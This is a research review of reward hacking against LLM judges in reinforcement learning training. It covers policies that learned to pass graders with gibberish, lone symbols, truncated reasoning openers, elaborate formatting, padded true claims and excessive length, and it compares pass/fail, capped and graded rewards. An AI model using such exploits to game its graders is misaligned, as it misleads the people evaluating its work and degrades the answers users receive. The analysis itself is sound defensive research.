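Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *From Accuracy to Robustness* that choosing a judge by its accuracy on ordinary answers, as developers often do, can favor the wrong judge. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on maths problems with a two-part grader. A rule-based checker graded each answer first, and a small language model reconsidered the answers it rejected. The second grader was either an ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter model or a version the researchers had fine-tuned to grade answers.

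Fine-tuning made the judge more accurate. Among answers the rules had rejected, it accepted 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and 73% of its acceptances were right, up from 68%. But after about 450 training steps, the reward from the fine-tuned judge suddenly increased, and GPT-4o's grades for the same policy later fell steeply. The policy had learned to submit single symbols or long stretches of gibberish. Its best average accuracy on six maths benchmarks was 55.6%, compared with 57.3% when the ordinary judge did the second step and 55.0% with the rules alone.

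The exploitation also occurred on two other training sets. On a second collection of maths problems, it began at about step 400, and the policy's best accuracy was 55.5%, compared with 58.7% with the rules alone. On general science questions, the reward and GPT-4o's grades diverged after about 200 steps.

Huang and colleagues detected no exploitation of the ordinary judge, even though it had failed many of their tests. It accepted empty symbols 24% of the time and gibberish 21%, compared with 30% and 11% for the fine-tuned judge. These averages don't explain why the policy exploited only the fine-tuned judge. The researchers suggest that their policy wasn't capable enough to find the ordinary judge's weaknesses.

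Lyu and colleagues offer a simpler explanation. They tested the same two judges on individual strings and found much larger differences. The fine-tuned judge accepted one symbol on 63% of problems, and the ordinary judge accepted it on 13%. The averages hid this because acceptance can vary widely between strings of the same kind. With the same planted exploits on hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs. It exploited the ordinary judge in only one run, which was also the only one with that judge where the highest exposure reached 1.92.

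Fine-tuning a judge doesn't always cause this problem. Huang and colleagues also tested xVerify, a judge fine-tuned to give a verdict without writing out its reasoning first. It accepted at most about 1% of the attacks in each of six categories. When they trained a policy against its 3-billion-parameter version, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's grades. A smaller version also resisted exploitation in every run of Lyu and colleagues' experiment. Huang and colleagues suggest that a judge's written reasoning gives an exploit more chances to influence the verdict, but they didn't isolate this from the other differences between the judges.

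### Exploits that nobody planted

Planting exploits let Lyu and colleagues vary their propensity, but their experiment therefore provides little evidence about how often exploitation starts by itself. Of 174,760 responses from their original policy, only 19 matched any of the 14 exploits. Even if a judge had accepted all 19, their combined exposure would have been below 0.03, about 70 times lower than that of any exploit that took hold first. Three runs without planted exploits, against the most vulnerable judge, showed no exploitation within 300 steps. Extending the fitted curve to such low exposure would put the onset at around step 10,000, but this estimate is unreliable because it is so far outside the data.

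The evidence that a larger planted share causes more exploitation is also slightly weaker than the evidence for the main result. In the runs with the four main judges, an exploit took hold in none of 112 cases at the 0.3% share, two at 1.2% and seven at 4%. The preplanned test of this trend gave a p-value of 0.056. All the main runs with exploitation started from just three fine-tuned versions of one small policy.

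But Huang and colleagues planted nothing, and their policy still found exploits. One difference is that they sampled 8,192 answers per step, 32 times as many as Lyu and colleagues. An exploit that appears once in 100,000 answers would turn up about every 12 steps in their runs, compared with every 390 steps in the smaller ones. It wouldn't necessarily spread 32 times as fast, because each appearance may count for less in a larger batch. Their policy was also a different model, without instruction tuning, and they didn't measure how often it produced the exploits before training.

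*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes another case in which nobody planted the judge's error. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on 30,000 questions, using REINFORCE with a small KL penalty. A 72-billion-parameter judge compared each response with a reference answer and replied yes or no. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 other questions, 94% of its responses contained only the same short reasoning opener. The judge marked about 90% of the policy's responses as correct.

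This exploit was probably easy for the policy to find. Ordinary solutions often begin with such phrases, so the policy only had to stop writing after the introduction. Fake instructions to the grader would require a much less usual sequence of words. The judge was also very lenient. Across ten short, empty responses and five test sets, it accepted an average of 67%, compared with 15% for GPT-4o, 12% for Claude 4 Sonnet and 6% for OpenAI's o1.

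A larger judge was not necessarily safer. A 7-billion-parameter model from the same family as the 72-billion-parameter judge accepted only 13%. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges sometimes solve the question themselves and compare the reference with their own solution instead of with the submitted response. In line with this, removing the question from the grading prompt cut the large judge's acceptance rate from 88% to zero on school maths and from 79% to 3% on competition maths. On a set of general reasoning questions, the rate fell only from 62% to 50%.

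Huang and colleagues tested the same 72-billion-parameter model with six kinds of attack, and it accepted each at most 1.3% of the time. Most of the attacks were different, and so was the prompt, which left out the question and told the judge to reject nonsensical answers. An acceptance rate therefore applies to a judge with a particular prompt, and a developer who changes the prompt should measure the rate again.

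More recent judges can still have isolated weaknesses. Lyu and colleagues found that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model from 2026, accepted one of their 14 exploits on 85% of problems and almost never accepted the other 13. They correctly predicted that a policy which rarely produced that exploit would not learn it within 300 steps.

### When training itself changes the propensity

Exposure uses the propensity at the start of training, but an exploit can also become more common as the policy learns the task. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* provides some evidence of this from eight experiments with graded rewards. Each experiment gave a fixed bonus for one feature, such as certain words, self-praise or a particular format. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of them, starting anywhere from step 68 to step 478. The bonus was the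 same size in every experiment, so the variation probably came mostly from the policy and the task.

Exploitation began sooner when the feature was relatively more common in successful answers. When the odds of finding it during the first 60 steps were about equal in successful and unsuccessful answers, exploitation began between steps 68 and 116. When the odds were about half as high in successful answers, it began between steps 460 and 478. The proposed explanation is that a policy learning to answer well also picks up whatever tends to accompany good answers. This is only a correlation across six cases, but it suggests that a harmless-looking habit of good answers may deserve more attention than a bizarre string.

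The researchers suggest that two experiments showed no exploitation because the rewarded feature was too rare for the policy to discover in time. How easily the policy could produce a feature also seemed to affect how fast its exploitation grew. When the researchers asked for the rewarded format, the policy produced it only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features. Exploitation of the format grew more slowly once it began.

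### A formatting exploit after 400 quiet steps

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) reports a case that began as an anomaly in an unrelated project, which compared 16 training runs using four models and four mixtures of tasks. For questions from HotpotQA, a factual question-answering dataset, GPT-4o compared each response with the reference answer. The response earned a reward of 1 if GPT-4o judged it correct and 0 otherwise.

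One run, which trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B only on HotpotQA, showed almost no improvement for about 400 steps. Its judged accuracy then jumped from around 30% to 95% on HotpotQA and from around 5% to 95% on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions not used in training. None of the other 15 runs did anything similar. GPT-4o was the judge in both training and evaluation, so the evaluation scores were subject to the same biases.

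The responses had become longer and more elaborately formatted, with headings, bullet points, bold text and invented sections of background information. On HotpotQA, 59% of them contained headings, compared with at most 22% in any other run.

Su checked whether the answers had improved by looking for the reference answer, or its significant words, in each response. On a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions, the share of responses GPT-4o marked correct rose from 5.3% before training to 31.3% at the end, while the share that matched the reference went from 8.0% to 6.7%. Word matching can miss a correct paraphrase, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

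The post reports judged accuracy on SimpleQA as 95% on the training curve but 31.3% on the fixed sample at the end, and Su doesn't explain why they differ so much. The checks all use the fixed sample, so they support a smaller effect than the curve suggests. The post's summary also describes 6.7% as the share of *correct* responses that contained the reference, but its table shows that this is the share of all responses. About 15% of the responses that GPT-4o marked correct contained the reference.

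To check whether the judge was inconsistent, Su had it grade the same responses five more times. Judged accuracy on SimpleQA stayed between 32% and 34%, and 95% to 97% of individual responses received the same grade every time. The errors were therefore a bias that the policy could exploit.

Su then had other models reformat the responses without changing their answers, and GPT-4o graded them again.

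| Model that wrote the response | Questions | Original | Reformatted by GPT-4o | Reformatted by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | SimpleQA | 5.3% | 17.3% | 20.0% |
| After exploitation | SimpleQA | 31.3% | 41.3% | 30.0% |
| Before training | HotpotQA | 24.0% | 31.3% | 36.0% |
| After exploitation | HotpotQA | 50.7% | 46.7% | 45.3% |

Reformatting helped the untrained model every time, which suggests that GPT-4o favored the formatting itself. Su says the trained model gained little because it had already adapted to the judge's preferences. This fits three of the four comparisons, but the trained model's SimpleQA score rose by 10 points when GPT-4o did the reformatting. This interpretation also depends on the reformatting models not having added or corrected any facts, and Su reports no reference-match check on the reformatted versions.

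Nobody measured the exploit's propensity or acceptance rate before training, so we can't tell whether exposure would have predicted this case. The sudden jump is still consistent with gradual growth. Suppose an exploit begins in one output out of 1,000 and its odds double every 50 steps. It makes up about 6% of outputs at step 300, 20% at step 400, 51% at step 500 and 80% at step 600. A chart of average reward would look nearly flat for most of that time.

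Exposure might also help explain why the two mixtures that included HotpotQA didn't produce the exploit in the same model. HotpotQA supplied only 40% to 45% of their questions, so the exploit would have had fewer than half as many chances per step to earn this reward. If onset were inversely proportional to exposure, the exploit would have appeared after roughly 900 to 1,000 steps. The other tasks may also have discouraged the new style. Lower exposure can't explain why the three other models trained only on HotpotQA were unaffected.

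Su later switched to a much shorter grading prompt and saw no further exploitation in many more runs. The shorter prompt may have fixed the problem, but exploitation was already rare, occurring in only one of the 12 original runs that used the HotpotQA reward. At that rate, 20 further runs would all avoid it by chance about 18% of the time.

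## Do outputs end up just above the cutoff?

Training doesn't necessarily leave most outputs just above the cutoff, even though a 7.1 earns the same reward as a 9.5. Whether it does depends on how training can change the policy's outputs and on whether a higher score has any downside for the policy.

Suppose the base model's scores on a prompt follow a normal distribution with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, and the cutoff is 7. The table shows where the scores end up under different kinds of change. These figures, and the others in this section that use the same distribution, are calculated from these assumptions and don't come from an experiment.

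| What training does | Pass rate | Average score of passes | Passes that score below 7.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet (base model) | 2.3% | 7.37 | 73% |
| Reweights the existing outputs | 100% | 7.37 | 73% |
| Shifts every score up by 4 | 97.7% | 9.06 | 4.5% |
| Narrows the spread to 0.1 around a mean of 7.25 | 99.4% | 7.25 | 99% |
| Narrows the spread to 0.1 around a mean of 9 | 100% | 9.00 | 0% |

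Every trained policy in the table passes at least 97% of the time, but the share of passes that barely clear the cutoff ranges from none to nearly all.

### Reweighting, shifting and narrowing

If training only makes passing outputs more common, the ideal result is the base model conditioned on passing. Passes then cluster just above the cutoff of 7 because higher scores were already rare in the base model, where 73% of passes lay within half a point of the cutoff. On an easier prompt, where the base scores average 7, reweighting leaves only 38% of passes that close. So even if a trained policy's outputs gather just above the cutoff, that doesn't show that training pulled them there.

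Real policies also tend to concentrate on a few outputs. If random drift left only one passing output, and each output's chance of being the one left were proportional to its base probability, the remaining output would score below 7.5 about 73% of the time. But if the policy concentrated on an exploit that the judge always scores at 9.5, all its outputs would score 9.5, and moving the cutoff from 7 to 8 wouldn't change that.

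Training may instead teach a skill or habit that raises every score. The mean then keeps rising past the cutoff, because the slope of the pass rate never reaches zero, though it falls from 0.054 at a mean of 9 to 0.004 at a mean of 10. If plain REINFORCE adjusts the mean directly and follows the exact slope, moving from 9 to 10 takes more than three times as long as moving from 5 to 9. A run of limited length would therefore seem to settle about two points above the cutoff, at a distance that depends on the spread of the scores and the length of the run.

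Narrowing the spread helps only when the mean is above the cutoff. Below it, a wider spread passes more often, so a policy that starts at a mean of 5 should first become more varied. If training can adjust the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ directly, and follows the slope of the pass rate in both, then

$$\frac{d\sigma}{d\mu} = -\frac{\mu - 7}{\sigma}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad (\mu-7)^2 + \sigma^2 \text{ stays constant.}$$

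The policy moves along a circle around the cutoff. It starts at a mean of 5 with a standard deviation of 1, so the constant is 5. The standard deviation grows to 2.24 as the mean reaches 7, then shrinks back to 1 at a mean of 9. Given unlimited time, all the outputs would gather at a score of 9.24, more than two points above the cutoff. A policy that started closer to the cutoff would finish closer to it. (A real network has no separate controls for its mean and its spread, so the exact path means little, but the example shows that outputs can gather tightly without gathering at the cutoff.)

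How far answers score above the cutoff determines how many passes depend on the judge's bias. Suppose every answer uses headings and gets the extra point for them. An answer that scores between 7 and 8 passes only because of its headings. After reweighting, 94% of passes fall in this range, compared with only 14% after a shift to a mean of 9. But if the shift itself came from better exploits instead of better work, a large margin above the cutoff would not show that the answers deserved to pass.

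### What moves the resting point

Training can't target a score just above the cutoff, such as 7.1, because the reward depends only on whether an answer passes, not on how far its score is from the cutoff. The policy can only learn which kinds of answers fail more often. At a high pass rate, training mainly removes answers that still score below the cutoff, because a single failure in a GRPO group of eight has seven times the weight of each pass.

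When the judge is noisy, answers just above the cutoff sometimes fail, so the policy can raise its pass rate by scoring higher. Noise also changes the result of reweighting. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, and a developer repeatedly filters the base model's outputs through this judge, with fresh noise each time. After one round, the average underlying score is 6.96, slightly below the cutoff, because many weak answers pass by luck. After ten rounds it is 7.87, and after a hundred it is 8.40. Without noise, it would reach 7.37 in the first round and stay there.

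Costs work in the other direction. A KL penalty stops the climb at the point where a further increase in the mean would cost as much as it gains. Moving a normal distribution from a mean of 5 to a mean of $\mu$, with its standard deviation fixed at 1, produces a KL divergence of $(\mu-5)^2/2$. The policy therefore comes to rest where

$$\phi(\mu - 7) = \beta\,(\mu - 5),$$

with $\phi$ the height of the standard bell curve.

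| $\beta$ | Mean score at rest | Pass rate | Passes that score below 7.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.83 | 80% | 21% |
| 0.01 | 9.13 | 98% | 3.6% |
| 0.001 | 9.96 | 99.8% | 0.5% |

The penalties developers actually use are often near the bottom of this table, where they would hardly hold the mean down at all.

This assumes that shifting is the only option. A policy that can also reweight its outputs can pass with less divergence. Dymetman's formula gives the divergence needed to pass every time as the negative logarithm of the base pass rate, or 3.8 here. Shifting the mean to 9 requires a divergence of 8 and still leaves 2.3% of the answers failing. A KL penalty therefore favors the solution that clusters just above the cutoff, provided the policy is flexible enough to reach it.

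Higher scores may also carry a penalty. Suppose a better answer has to be longer, and a length penalty subtracts 0.05 from the reward for each extra point of score. If the policy's scores have a standard deviation of 1, their mean settles at 9.04. If the policy has already learned to pass and the standard deviation is 0.2, the mean settles at 7.54. Adding judge noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 raises this to 8.25. Tight clustering just above the cutoff therefore seems most likely when a policy's scores vary little, the judge has little noise and the penalty for higher scores is large.

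### Scores from a task with an exact grader

The natural test is to train on pass/fail rewards, record the judge's raw scores and see where they fall. No one appears to have published this measurement for a biased judge. The pass rate can't show where the scores fall, because Cole proves that every score can move proportionally toward or away from the cutoff without changing any verdict.

The closest experiment is in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, where a model has to draw a box around an object in an image. The score is the overlap between the model's box and the correct one, from 0 to 1. The researchers turned this score into a pass/fail reward with a cutoff of 0.5 or 0.75, and compared both versions with a method that learned from the full score. They measured how many boxes reached each of three levels of overlap.

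| Training reward | Overlap above 0.5 | Overlap above 0.75 | Overlap above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail, cutoff 0.5 | about 78% | 30% | 2% |
| Pass/fail, cutoff 0.75 | about 78% | 63% | 24% |
| Full overlap score | about 78% | 63% | 39% |

Raising the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.75 more than doubled the share of boxes with an overlap above 0.75. The model could evidently draw these tighter boxes, but under the lower cutoff they earned no more reward than boxes that just passed. This is evidence, at least on this task, against the idea that pass/fail training generally moves the whole distribution far past the cutoff.

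The data don't show a tight cluster just above the cutoff either. With the cutoff at 0.5, about 62% of the passing boxes had an overlap below 0.75, compared with 50% if they had been spread evenly between the cutoff and 1. With the cutoff at 0.75, about 62% had an overlap below 0.9, compared with 60% for an even spread. The clearest difference was at the top of the range, where only about 3% of the boxes that passed the 0.5 cutoff had an overlap above 0.9, compared with 20% for an even spread.

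These results could mean that the policy mostly shifted probability among boxes it could already produce, or that its scores rose somewhat and then stalled. Telling these apart would require the untrained model's scores on the same images. The grader was also a geometric formula that gave no credit for headings or confident phrases, so the experiment can't show whether exploits stop at the cutoff.

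### Answer lengths under a token limit

A hard limit on length is another kind of cutoff, and length is easy to measure. *ThinkPrune* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained reasoning models with GRPO on competition mathematics. The training program discarded everything after a token limit, so the reward was 1 if the model reached a correct answer within the limit and 0 otherwise. If outputs end up just within the limit, average length should fall as the limit is lowered.

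For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the average lengths in tokens on two sets of test problems were:

| Training limit | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 (harder) |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 5,560 | 15,484 |
| 4,000 | 2,709 | 8,301 |
| 3,000 | 2,557 | 7,968 |
| 2,000 | 2,356 | 7,574 |
| 4,000, then 3,000, then 2,000 | 1,938 | 5,631 |

The limit had a large effect, but the lengths didn't track it. Halving the limit from 4,000 to 2,000 shortened the answers by only 13% on MATH-500 and 9% on AIME. With the 4,000-token limit, the average answer on MATH-500 stopped well short of what the reward allowed. On AIME it was about twice the limit. (The tests allowed up to 32,768 tokens, so a long answer could still be correct there.)

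Hou and colleagues interpret the long answers on AIME as a sign that the model kept its ability to think deeply about difficult problems. The shortage of passes may also partly explain their length. When no sampled answer to a problem fits within the limit, every reward is 0, so GRPO has no signal for shortening the answers.

For this model, lowering the limit in stages produced answers 18% shorter on MATH-500 than imposing 2,000 tokens from the start, although both runs finished with the same cutoff. A second 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged almost the same length either way (1,881 and 1,880 tokens). Staged training also involved more rounds of optimization, so the extra training may explain the first model's shorter answers, rather than the order of the limits.

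These figures are averages, so they are a weak test of clustering. A mean of 2,709 tokens could come from many answers near 2,700, or from a mixture of very short ones and some that run far past 4,000. The prompts also told the model its limit, whereas a policy facing a judge's hidden cutoff would not know where the cutoff was. And for each model, the researchers reported the version with the shortest answers among those whose accuracy had not fallen too far.

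Lengths do stay near a target when the training rule keeps them there. *LACONIC* (2026) trained a similar model with a token budget and a length penalty whose strength the training program kept adjusting. Over 300 steps, with budgets from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, the average length quickly fell below the budget and then stayed close to it. An adjustable penalty can increase when answers exceed the budget and decrease when they fall below it, which a plain pass/fail reward cannot do.

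### Rewards held at a threshold

An older paper, *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023), applied the same idea to rewards. The researchers trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to continue everyday conversations using two imperfect rewards. One measured word overlap with a reference reply, and the other checked whether the reply had the right intent, such as asking a question. Raising either reward's average past a certain value made the replies worse on a separate set of measures, so the researchers set targets at those values, 0.23 for overlap and 0.48 for intent. The training program then adjusted each reward's weight according to how far its average was from the target.

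Whether the average rewards ended up near their targets depended on the form of the constraint. When they had to equal the targets, both came close. When they only had to reach the targets, the intent reward kept rising past its target. When they had to stay at or below the targets, the averages remained lower, although the rewards in one such run swung widely during training. An average reward can therefore stay near a threshold if the training program measures how far the average is from the threshold and corrects it in both directions.

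An average at a threshold also doesn't mean that individual outputs score at the threshold. The intent reward in this experiment was pass/fail, worth 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, so an average of 0.48 meant that roughly 48% of the replies matched.

### Exam marks and a missing measurement

The best-known clusters of scores at pass marks come from exams taken by people. *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* (Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, 2019) studied New York's Regents exams, which high school students must pass to graduate. The main cutoffs were 55 and 65 out of 100, and teachers graded the exams at the students' own schools. Between 2004 and 2010, teachers raised more than 40% of the scores in core subjects that would have landed just below a cutoff, or about 6% of all tests. The practice fell by about 80% in 2011, when the state told schools to stop re-scoring exams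 that had narrowly failed, and disappeared in 2012, when teachers from other schools took over the grading.

Those graders knew each student's score and the cutoff, so they could add exactly the missing points. The students didn't have the charts that converted their answers into final scores, so Dee and colleagues consider it virtually impossible for a student to aim for an exact score. A policy is more like the students, although it gets thousands of attempts and a verdict on each. The Regents results therefore aren't evidence that pass/fail training produces the same pattern.

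A developer could easily measure this pattern directly by training a policy on verdicts alone while saving the judge's raw score for every output. The developer could then compare the trained policy's passes with the base model's passes on the same prompts. The two sets of passes should have nearly the same distribution of scores if training only reweights outputs, and different distributions if it shifts or narrows the scores. With a base pass rate of 2.3%, 10,000 samples from the base model would yield about 230 passes, enough to estimate the share below 7.5 to within about three percentage points (one standard error).

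Whole-number scores couldn't reveal clustering within half a point, so the developer would need finer scores or the average of several gradings. Repeated gradings would also separate an answer's usual score from a lucky one. The developer could train further policies with cutoffs of 6 and 8 to see whether the cluster moves with the cutoff or stays at the score of some favored output. A more careful grader could estimate how much of each passing score came from quality and how much from bias, which the judge's scores can't show at any precision.

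## Do pass/fail rewards get exploited less than graded scores?

In most published comparisons, policies trained on pass/fail rewards, or at least coarser ones, kept more of their general ability or took longer to start exploiting the judge than policies trained on graded scores. But these experiments usually changed other things besides the cutoff, and in one case adding a cutoff to an exploitable score didn't fix it.

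### A factuality check against graded rewards

Chen and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models, with 8 billion and 4 billion parameters, on users' questions that call for facts. They compared their pass/fail reward, which fails any answer that contradicts retrieved web pages, with two graded rewards. VeriScore splits an answer into separate claims and gives the share that retrieved text supports. The other was a language model's rating of overall quality from 0 to 10. The results for the larger model were:

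| | Before training | Pass/fail | VeriScore | 0–10 quality rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect claims in long answers | 61.9% | 37.5% | 40.6% | 65.4% |
| Incorrect short answers | 60.6% | 27.6% | 42.3% | 58.4% |
| AlpacaEval win rate | 54.7% | 53.9% | 42.2% | 55.0% |
| Average of ten ability benchmarks | 61.6 | 62.2 | 59.6 | 60.6 |

AlpacaEval measures how often a language model prefers the policy's answers to reference answers, with an adjustment for length. Relative to the starting model, the win rate fell by 1.4% under the pass/fail reward and by 22.8% under VeriScore. The gap between the two rewards was smaller for the smaller model, whose win rate rose from 41.7% to 43.0% under pass/fail and fell to 38.4% under VeriScore.

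The grading was reasonably independent of the rewards, because a Qwen model supplied the pass/fail and VeriScore rewards, while GPT-4.1 and its smaller version graded the long answers. The test for incorrect claims extracts claims and checks each one, as VeriScore does, so if anything it should have favored the graded reward.

However, the two factuality rewards measure different things. VeriScore is the share of an answer's claims that the retrieved text supports, so a policy can raise it by adding true statements. If the text supports four of ten claims, adding two trivially true ones raises the score from 40% to 50%. Chen and colleagues saw the VeriScore policy add irrelevant facts and safe generalities. Under the pass/fail reward, an answer with a contradiction fails no matter how many true statements it contains.

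The pass/fail reward also gives full marks for "I don't know". On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, the trained model declined to answer 55.2% of the time. Its share of wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8%, while correct answers fell only from about 20% to 18%. This change is useful, but it comes from giving credit for "I don't know", which a graded reward could also do.

Early stopping also complicates the comparison. Chen and colleagues stopped a run when any ability benchmark dropped by more than 10%. The VeriScore runs ended after 1,000 steps, while the others typically lasted 2,000. The pass/fail policy therefore stayed within the limit for longer, which is evidence in its favor. But the rule would also have stopped a pass/fail run that declined too far, so the results don't show what would happen if training continued without it.

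The KL penalty may also have restrained training differently under the two rewards. When all eight answers to a prompt get the same pass/fail verdict, only the penalty affects the update. Eight VeriScore values are less likely to be identical, and GRPO enlarges even tiny differences between them. If seven answers score 0.80 and one scores 0.81, the last gets a weight of +2.65 and the others get −0.38, the same weights as for one pass and seven fails. A trivial stylistic advantage can therefore cause an equally large update under a graded reward.

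### Is the protection inherent?

Chen and colleagues did three further runs that help separate the effect of the cutoff from the effects of the rest of the design. They report the results as points on a plot, so the effect sizes are hard to judge.

In one run, the reward was the share of claims that didn't contradict the documents. This still targeted contradictions but gave partial credit, and the policy learned to produce true but less relevant statements. In another, the same verifier rated factuality from 0 to 10, and the policy exploited the verifier's bias toward certain styles. Both results suggest that the all-or-nothing verdict helped. However, the second comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of a cutoff, because the instructions also differed. In the graded version, the verifier was told to rate its confidence that the answer contained an error, whereas in the pass/fail version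 it was told to fail an answer only for a clear contradiction.

The third run put a cutoff of 0.5 on VeriScore itself. This is much closer to a direct test, because the underlying score stayed the same. The reward remained sensitive to style and the policy still became less useful, so adding a cutoff to an exploitable score was not enough. One likely reason is that padding can still raise an answer's score to the cutoff. In the example above, the answer that went from 40% to 50% would now go from fail to pass.

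These results don't support the claim that a binary reward "inherently" resists hacking. The benefit seems to have come from applying a strict rule to the whole answer, which padding couldn't satisfy. But a policy can pass that rule more often by making fewer claims. Suppose each claim independently has a 5% chance of contradicting the documents. An answer with 30 claims then passes 21% of the time, one with 13 passes 51% of the time and one with five passes 77% of the time. Deleting claims at random therefore raises the pass rate even if the policy is no better at telling true claims from false ones.

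In the main runs, the policy learned to some extent to tell correct claims from incorrect ones. Its biographies shrank from an average of 30.0 claims to 13.6, while the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. With too small a KL penalty, the same incentive led to the short, uninformative answers that Chen and colleagues also found. The policy makes fewer claims in both cases, and the verdict alone isn't enough to tell which has happened.

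### A later start to the exploitation

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Echo-N1*, compared discrete and continuous rewards from the same judge model. They were building a chatbot for emotional companionship, where no program can check whether a reply is good. For the judge, they fine-tuned WorldPM-72B, a reward model that gives each reply a single number, on pairs of better and worse replies.

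The fine-tuned judge picked the better reply in 98% of held-out pairs. In training, however, the policy quickly learned to write longer replies, which the judge scored higher, and their length rose until it hit the maximum. The judge probably scored long replies higher because the better replies in its training data were usually longer.

Zhang and colleagues first replaced the raw score with the judge's estimated probability that the reply was better than a fixed reference reply. Exploitation then began after about 4,000 training samples instead of about 3,000. They also replaced the probability with a discrete reward based on whether the reply beat the reference, which puts the cutoff at the reference reply's quality. They report that the discrete reward performed better than the continuous one and delayed exploitation, but don't give a figure for the delay.

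The pass/fail reward delayed the exploitation but didn't prevent it, because the judge still preferred long replies and a longer reply could still turn a loss against the reference into a win. The evidence also comes only from curves of reward and reply length. A separate assessment of how good each policy's replies were just before the exploitation began would have been useful.

In the same project, the policy did exploit some pass/fail rewards. One reward was 1 if a general-purpose language model judged that a human had written the reply. That reward kept rising as the policy's text grew stranger. Zhang and colleagues then trained their own judge, which was given only the reply and was right 90.8% of the time on its test set. The policy learned to sound natural while ignoring logical consistency. A version that was also given the conversation was slightly less accurate, at 89.5%, but gave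 a more balanced result. Both versions issued only two verdicts, so the improvement in this case came from giving the judge the context it needed.

### The flat top and the hard step

A cutoff changes a graded score in two ways. If the cutoff is 7, a 9 earns no more than a 7, and a 6 earns no more than a 4, so the reward jumps between 6 and 7. A *capped* score only removes the extra reward above the cap. With a cap of 7, a 4 earns 4 and a 6 earns 6, but a 7 and a 9 both earn 7.

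The table shows the GRPO weights for two invented groups of eight answers. One group has an exploit that scores 10, two honest answers that pass with a score of 8 and five answers that fail with a score of 5. In the other group, which appeared earlier, no honest answer passes.

| Group | Answer | Raw score | Capped at 7 | Pass/fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work can pass | Exploit, 10 | +1.94 | +1.29 | +1.29 |
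| | Honest, 8 | +0.87 | +1.29 | +1.29 |
| | Failing, 5 | −0.74 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| Honest work always fails | Exploit, 7.5 | +1.70 | +1.46 | +2.65 |
| | Honest, 6 | +0.46 | +0.56 | −0.38 |
| | Honest, 4 | −1.19 | −1.24 | −0.38 |

When honest answers can pass, the cap protects against the exploit as much as the cutoff does, because the exploit no longer gets more reward than honest answers. When honest answers always fail, the cap is better than either alternative because it gives the exploit the least weight and reinforces the better honest answers, which the cutoff discourages.

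A pass/fail reward does have an advantage on answers far below the cutoff. A capped score still rewards headings on those answers, so it can teach a policy to add headings to bad answers.

Zhang and colleagues' results offer some evidence on which part matters in practice. The usual formula for the probability that a reply beats a reference is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s - s_{\text{ref}})}},$$

where $s$ and $s_{\text{ref}}$ are the two scores. It rises steeply near the reference and levels off well above it. A reply 3 points ahead earns 0.953 and one 5 points ahead earns 0.993, so the extra 2 points are worth only 0.04. If Zhang and colleagues used this formula, their first change flattened the reward without adding a hard step. (Subtracting the reference's score has no effect by itself under GRPO, because it shifts every reply to a prompt equally.) The delay from 3,000 to 4,000 samples would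 then come from the flattening alone.

The discrete reward may also have helped by creating exact ties. Suppose four replies in a group are 3 points ahead of the reference and four are 5 points ahead. Their probabilities are nearly equal, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the lower four get a weight of −1 and the upper four get +1, just as they would under the raw score. Under the discrete reward, all eight tie and the group has no effect on training. So once all the replies in a group have reached the top of the reward curve, the curve may offer little protection unless it is completely flat there. A cap would also create exact ties.

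### Grouping scores that are too close to separate

*Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method designed to give equally good answers the same score. It calls a reward model *oversensitive* if it scores such answers differently. In one example, the task is to name someone who won at Wimbledon in 2019. A reward model called Skywork gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who both won titles that year, and −18.8 to Jack Sock, who didn't. The two correct answers differed more in score than either did from the wrong one, and no cutoff could pass both winners and reject Sock.

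In their theory, a cutoff works perfectly if answers fall into distinct levels of quality and the bias is always less than half the gap between neighboring levels. A better answer then always scores above a worse one, so a cutoff midway between the levels removes the bias without hiding any real difference. In the running example, suppose answers deserve either a 5 or an 8 and headings add a point. A cutoff of 7 then gives the right verdict every time. These assumptions fail if some answers deserve a 6.5, or if an exploit adds four points.

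In practice, nobody knows where the levels lie. Viswanathan and colleagues estimate the reward model's uncertainty by randomly switching off parts of the network and measuring how much its scores change. They then group answers whose scores are too close to separate. The method doesn't require retraining the reward model.

Two experiments compared policies trained on raw rewards with policies trained on grouped rewards. The first mixed a reward for following instructions with an irrelevant reward for style. Training on the raw mixture greatly exaggerated the style and made the policy worse at following instructions, while training on the grouped rewards preserved its performance. The second, more realistic experiment used popular reward models and measured the policies on separate tests of instruction following and maths. Policies trained on grouped rewards never did significantly worse than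 those trained on raw rewards, and often did much better.

This is good evidence, from the same reward models with independent tests, that removing fine distinctions from a reward can reduce exploitation. But the method can produce more than two levels, and it chooses the boundaries from the model's uncertainty instead of imposing a single pass mark. An exploit that makes the reward model confidently give a very high score would still be placed in a better group than honest work.

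### The cost of a weaker signal

In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) describes pass/fail rewards as two plateaus with a cliff and recommends graded rewards wherever quality can be measured. Verma's main concern is the loss of signal when every answer in a group gets the same verdict. Verma considers a pass/fail reward fine if the task really has only two outcomes and the policy already succeeds sometimes.

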